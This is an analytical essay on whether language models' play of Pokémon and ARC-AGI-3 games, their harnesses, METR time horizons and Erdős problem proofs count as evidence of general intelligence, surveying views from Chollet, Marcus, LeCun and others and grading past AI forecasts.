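When Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in Mt. Moon, many viewers took this as evidence that language models lack general intelligence, the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including new ones. When Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 finished their games, others saw progress towards it. Both conclusions depend on assumptions about what playing *Pokémon* tests.

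### Knowledge without success

The simplest argument against the models compares them with a child:

1. Many children finish *Pokémon Red* without a guide.
2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had read the guides and did not finish.
3. If the player who knows less does better, the difference comes from something other than knowledge.

Claude therefore lacked something children have. The 2025 essay *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* made a similar argument and suggested that the missing ability was executive function.

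Claude's defenders accept the conclusion but think Claude mainly lacked sight and memory. Togelius, quoted by NYU Tandon, also put understanding the pixels first among a language model's difficulties. In 2025, some viewers of the stream predicted that better vision, a mapping tool and a separate context for long-term planning would solve most of the problems.

Later runs support much of this reply. Opus 4.7 could see the switches in Victory Road and got past them, and Fable 5 finished a remake of the game from screenshots. But Opus 4.5 ignored the Card Key for weeks, even though the harness labelled items in text. The three models in Epoch's board-game test also did not improve with practice, although they received everything as text and could take notes.

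People also disagree about whether sight and memory are part of general intelligence. Poor sight reduces the information a player receives, and people don't consider a blind person less intelligent for missing a switch on a screen. But memory matters at least under Chollet's definition of intelligence as the skill a system gains from a given amount of experience. A system that loses most of its experience after 15 minutes is less intelligent by that measure.

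The second premise no longer holds for the newest models, which do finish. One sceptic wrote in 2025 that even an immediate win by Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not have changed their view, because guides and repeated fixes to the prompt could explain it. A failure can count more against general intelligence than a win counts for it. Suppose a generally intelligent system would finish the game 95 per cent of the time, and a system that relies on guides and its harness would finish 50 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a failure divides the odds of general intelligence by ten (0.05 / 0.50), while a win multiplies them by only 1.9 (0.95 / 0.50). A win is therefore weak but real evidence of general intelligence.

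### Help from the harness

Chollet and ARC Prize argue that help from a harness built for one game does not count as the model's own ability. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, they reason that a generally intelligent system can take on a new task without help designed for it, as ordinary people do with the ARC-AGI-3 games. A harness built for one game also contains its designer's understanding of the game, so a high score with it partly measures the designer's intelligence.

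The main objection is that people also work with notes and tools. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who finds a museum by looking up the address he wrote in his notebook. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so they count it as part of his mind. By the same reasoning, a model without its notes is like Otto without his notebook. Some people in the *Pokémon* debate have answered that candidates in exams and job interviews also go without help they would have at work. Others think that removing a good harness is more like switching off part of a person's brain.

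Clark and Chalmers also suggest that the notebook counts partly because Otto himself accepted its contents earlier. If a friend wrote the solution to the next puzzle in the notebook, we would learn little about Otto from his success. This condition helps us decide what counts as the player's own in many of the cases. The notes Claude wrote count as its own, and so does a program that Opus 4.8 wrote during a game. The list of options that Opus 5 kept rewriting for Jev does not count as Jev's.

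Both of ARC Prize's harnesses meet this standard, because neither contains knowledge of a particular game. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, relying only on its own notes.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the harsher criticism that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. That claim does not match ARC Prize's description of its tests. The harness used for the 99.9 per cent score changed what information Astra could retain, and Astra also set a record without it.

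Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a long-standing critic of language models, draws a different conclusion from the importance of harnesses. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) describes an interview published on 7 November 2026 in which he calls them symbolic AI under another name. In symbolic AI, an older tradition, people write the rules of reasoning by hand, which Marcus regards as ordinary programming. In his view, a language model inside a harness is therefore a hybrid of a neural network and symbolic AI. He has advocated such hybrids since well before these systems existed. He accuses companies of hiding their use of symbolic AI because their leaders committed themselves entirely to neural networks and because a simple story attracts investors.

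Infobae supports his view with the source code of Claude Code, which Anthropic published by mistake in March 2026. The code has more than 500,000 lines. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4 per cent of it is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs an instruction and the program carries it out.

The amount of code is a poor measure of how much it contributes. In Wang and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar games, Opus 4.8 scored about the same in plain Claude Code as in the researchers' own harness, so the extra infrastructure gave it no clear advantage there. The companies are also less secretive than Marcus suggests. Anthropic publishes advice on designing harnesses, and OpenAI publicly defended the settings that raised its score. But his more basic point is sound, because a network and a program produced these results together.

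The dispute matters less for predicting what AI will do in the workplace, because businesses will supply the best harness they can, and often human help too. It matters for predicting how a system will cope with a task nobody has prepared it for, since nobody will have built a harness for that task.

### A game that cannot be lost

The most serious doubt about *Pokémon* as a test of planning comes from people who discussed the Claude stream in 2025. Players never lose important progress, such as badges or victories over gym leaders, and the story leads them from one obstacle to the next. Each obstacle is a fairly self-contained problem of fighting or finding the way, so a player with some chance of passing each one will eventually finish without planning the whole game. Real long-term projects require someone to divide the work into steps and order them to reach the goal, but the game's designers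 have already done both.

A short calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose an attempt at obstacle *i* takes *t*ᵢ hours and succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, and the player can try again without limit. The expected time for the whole game is

*t*₁/*p*₁ + *t*₂/*p*₂ + … + *t*ₙ/*p*ₙ

If a player faces 20 obstacles in a game, each attempt at an obstacle takes an hour, and the player has a one in two chance of passing each of the first 19, those 19 take 38 hours on average. If the chance of passing the last is one in 500, it takes another 500 hours on average, which is 93 per cent of the 538-hour total. If any failure ended the game, the same player would finish about one game in 260 million.

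The pattern resembles the Opus 4.5 run, in which two buildings accounted for most of the steps. However, the calculation assumes that attempts are independent, whereas good notes raise the chance of success on later attempts and a false note can lower it almost to zero.

*Pokémon* does require some planning, because getting past a few obstacles takes items from much earlier in the game. Opus 4.5, for instance, had to go back for the gold teeth. But this example also supports the sceptics, because the mistake only wasted time, whereas a missed step in a real project may be impossible to fix.

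How quickly a model progresses through a game is better evidence of planning than whether it finishes. Persistence alone can hardly explain why Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road so much faster than Opus 4.5, though step counts are an imperfect measure of speed.

ARC Prize divides what it tests into exploration, modelling (working out how the surroundings behave), goal-setting, and planning and execution. *Pokémon* tests exploration and modelling, but it tests goal-setting only weakly because characters often tell the player what to do next. Simulated businesses and card games in which one death ends the attempt are better tests of planning, because early mistakes have lasting consequences. In Vending-Bench, a simulated business, models rarely recovered from a misunderstanding, though those results date from 2025 and do not cover the newest models.

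### Five hours of programming and weeks in one house

In January 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, put Opus 4.5's "50 per cent time horizon" at 320 minutes in *Time Horizon 1.1*. Around the same time, Opus 4.5 spent weeks inside a single building in *Pokémon*.

To measure a time horizon, METR has skilled people carry out tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task:

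P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, not how long it can work without failing. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 320 minutes would complete 80 per cent of 80-minute tasks and 20 per cent of tasks that take a person about 21 hours. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent reduction would still leave Opus 4.5 with a horizon of more than four hours.

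If the whole of *Pokémon Red* takes a person about 26 hours, the Cinnabar Mansion probably takes an hour or less. For a one-hour task, the formula gives Opus 4.5 a success rate of 84 per cent. Weeks of repeated failure are surprising at that rate, though a single failure would not be very surprising. A time horizon measured on software tasks does not predict how well a model will do at other tasks of the same length.

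One explanation is that developers have trained the models far more on programming than on video games. Togelius and colleagues, whose paper NYU Tandon summarises, describe programming as a kind of game with clear rules, definite goals and immediate feedback. They think models have effectively mastered this one game because of that extensive training. The web is full of programs, but its material on *Pokémon* is mostly advice rather than records of play.

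Another explanation is that software consists of text. A programmer's files are an exact record of the work, and an error message gives the line where the program failed. In the mansion, Opus 4.5 had to interpret a small picture and remember how the switches were set. Gemini played about as well from text when Zhang removed the pictures, which supports this explanation. The board-game results count against it being the full explanation, because models also did poorly there without having to read pictures.

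The remaining explanation is that models do better at tasks whose results are easy to check. A computer can test a program in seconds, so developers can let a model attempt millions of programming problems and reinforce what works. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expects Astra to do best in such verifiable fields, and he suspects the same of other recent models. Success in *Pokémon* is also easy to check, and Pleines and colleagues used it to train a network. But a badge may take hours of play to earn, and there is only one *Pokémon Red*, while a developer can generate any number of small programming tasks. Checkable rewards therefore seem to be part of why training covers some areas so much better than others, rather than a separate explanation.

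Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by changing how the model receives each task. They could give it the mansion as an exact text description that updates after every switch, and make it do a programming task from screenshots of an editor. If the main problem is vision, Opus 4.5 should do much better in the text mansion and much worse at programming from screenshots. If the main problem is training, the text mansion should remain hard.

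Results are also uneven for newer models and on tests other than *Pokémon*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, a small model from November 2026, at 81.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.55 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Both tests use coloured grids, yet skill at one barely carried over to the other. The leading models no longer have this gap. By 20 November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97 per cent on the games, although the list does not give the harness for each score.

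### Mathematics with no answer to remember

When a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, sceptics can't explain it as they explain many other successes, by saying that the answer, or something close to it, was in the training data. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports results on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems from Epoch AI. The set is named after Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of unsolved questions. GPT-6 Astra was the only model to solve two of them.

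Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step, verified both solutions. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because random text has almost no chance of forming a complete valid proof. Unless solutions already existed in some overlooked paper, Astra must have produced two arguments that were not in its training data.

These results are strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat stored answers. But a new proof may only combine known methods in a new order, as many proofs by human mathematicians do, so the results cannot establish that a model can invent a technique no document contains.

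Astra also solved only 3 per cent of the problems, at up to $300 per attempt. Further runs outside the official score cost well over $220,000 in total, so there were more than 700 of them if none cost more than $300. Its failure on the other 66 problems is weak evidence of any particular limit, because mathematicians had not solved those either.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means the same as Erdős's original question. OpenAI also claims that Astra helped to solve long-standing problems outside this set, but "helped" can mean anything from suggesting a useful reference to producing the whole proof.

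Mathematics, like programming, has the advantages of being written in text, having an enormous literature, and producing results that a program can check. Success in it does not establish that a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment. In July 2026, Alberto contrasted the newest models' ability to refute an Erdős conjecture with GPT-5.6's low score on ARC-AGI-3. Mathematical research and learning a small game were therefore separate abilities in that generation of models, but two months later Astra did well at both.

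### Where the researchers stand

François Chollet has changed his forecast but, judging by his foundation's statements, not his idea of intelligence. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". He expected it to be replaced by systems that adapt to new problems and build their own solutions, as human programmers do (The Decoder, *François Chollet on the end of scaling*).

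When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores then rose rapidly. In September he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI, Pixel Magazine reports. His change of mind is more informative than a reaction to a single impressive result because he had said in advance what would count as progress.

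In October, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted his older remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. The remark predates these results and fits poorly with his newer forecast. His claim about pretraining may still be correct, because the gains since then could have come mostly from reinforcement training and better memory.

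Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that the evidence for calling Astra AGI is lacking, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra already needs fewer actions than people do in these games, but ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can learn. ARC Prize also estimates that a player's brain uses energy worth less than a tenth of a cent per game, while Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. The comparison is rough, because the price of a model covers much more than electricity.

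On the day Astra was released, Marcus called it impressive and a genuine advance. He also saw it as vindicating his argument of many years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, because Astra writes precise symbolic descriptions of the games it plays. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks outside games.

The result only partly vindicates him. Astra's notes suggest that symbols are useful for learning a new game, but Astra developed the notation while playing, rather than getting it from ARC Prize's harness. This counts against any claim that engineers must build the symbols in by hand.

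Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced on 6 September that AGI had arrived. Marcus objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that Marcus thinks Astra still falls short of the usual definitions. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, an article from the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He helped write one definition of AGI but then turned to ten tasks from a bet, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

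Marcus made the bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, so he did not invent the tasks in response to Astra. Forrester still has a point if he uses a harder standard than his own definition. One of the ten tasks requires an AI system to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. As far as Marcus knew in September, no system had achieved any of the ten.

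In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, does not see large language models as a viable path to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system needs to learn how the physical world behaves from something richer than text. The models' poor vision in the *Pokémon* runs fits this argument, but its rapid improvement fits less well. Games on small grids cannot settle whether he is right, because they contain little of the physical world.

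According to NYU Tandon's summary, Togelius and his colleagues say that learning an unfamiliar game as fast as a skilled person is far beyond current capabilities. They think it would probably require new architectures, because language models lack ways to accumulate and refine knowledge over a long interaction. Results on ARC-AGI-3 have made the claim that models play unfamiliar games poorly out of date, at least for small games without chance or hidden opponents. The larger claim is about games that take tens of hours, and the nearest evidence is Hu's *Team Rocket* trial. Fable 5 kept learning in that trial but made slow progress, and it was a single run of a game with many familiar parts.

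*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) makes a similar case for new games. It describes much of the earlier work on generalisation as valuable but too reliant on simple games, often ones that a short formal language can describe. On this view, a test should measure how quickly a player forms a working model of an unfamiliar world. ARC-AGI-3 does this, but its worlds are small.

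Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here*). He thinks there may never be a single test for AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general.

By contrast, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI, though he left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. OpenAI benefits from the claim, and the score it stresses most comes from games whose makers reject that claim.

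Others make the more modest claim that general ability is rising steadily. Both accounts of Opus 4.7's win support this claim, since they describe small improvements in several abilities and no sudden leap. Epoch's index, which combines more than 50 tests, ranked Astra first among 267 models. But Pixel Magazine also reports that another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, initially gave Astra the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at mathematics and made far fewer false claims in one test of factual knowledge, but did worse at banking support and at reasoning over long texts. An average can therefore rise while some abilities decline, and whether it rises depends on which tests it includes.

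### Predictions that failed

Sceptics have repeatedly underestimated how soon particular weaknesses would disappear. In 2022 Marcus argued that deep learning was hitting a wall, and compiled lists of mistakes by OpenAI's GPT models. Scott Alexander pointed out in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that later versions fixed most of these mistakes. Marcus answered that the models still had no cognitive model of the world, and that their answers had improved mainly because they had more data. When GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, Marcus reported that it still struggled with the rules of chess. A year later he accepted that Astra builds symbolic models of new games, though nobody yet knows to what extent.

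ARC Prize expected models to keep needing more actions than people in unfamiliar games, but Astra needed fewer. Chollet reportedly wrote in February 2026 that the games would last about a year, but that scores would rise fast if companies targeted them. The games lasted less than six months after their release, and outsiders don't know how much companies had targeted them.

Optimists have more often been wrong about dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that checks prominent predictions, counted five settled forecasts by 4 September 2026, of which one had come true. An AI system did reach the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42. The site marks four others as failures:

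| Forecaster | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 |

Some of these predictions are easier to grade than others. "Join the workforce" could mean a few trial projects or the replacement of whole departments, so a forecaster might dispute the verdict. Musk's prediction failed on any ordinary reading, since Opus 4.5 ended 2025 unable to find its way through in-game buildings that children can navigate. The site also selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so one success in five is not a fair estimate of how often optimists are right.
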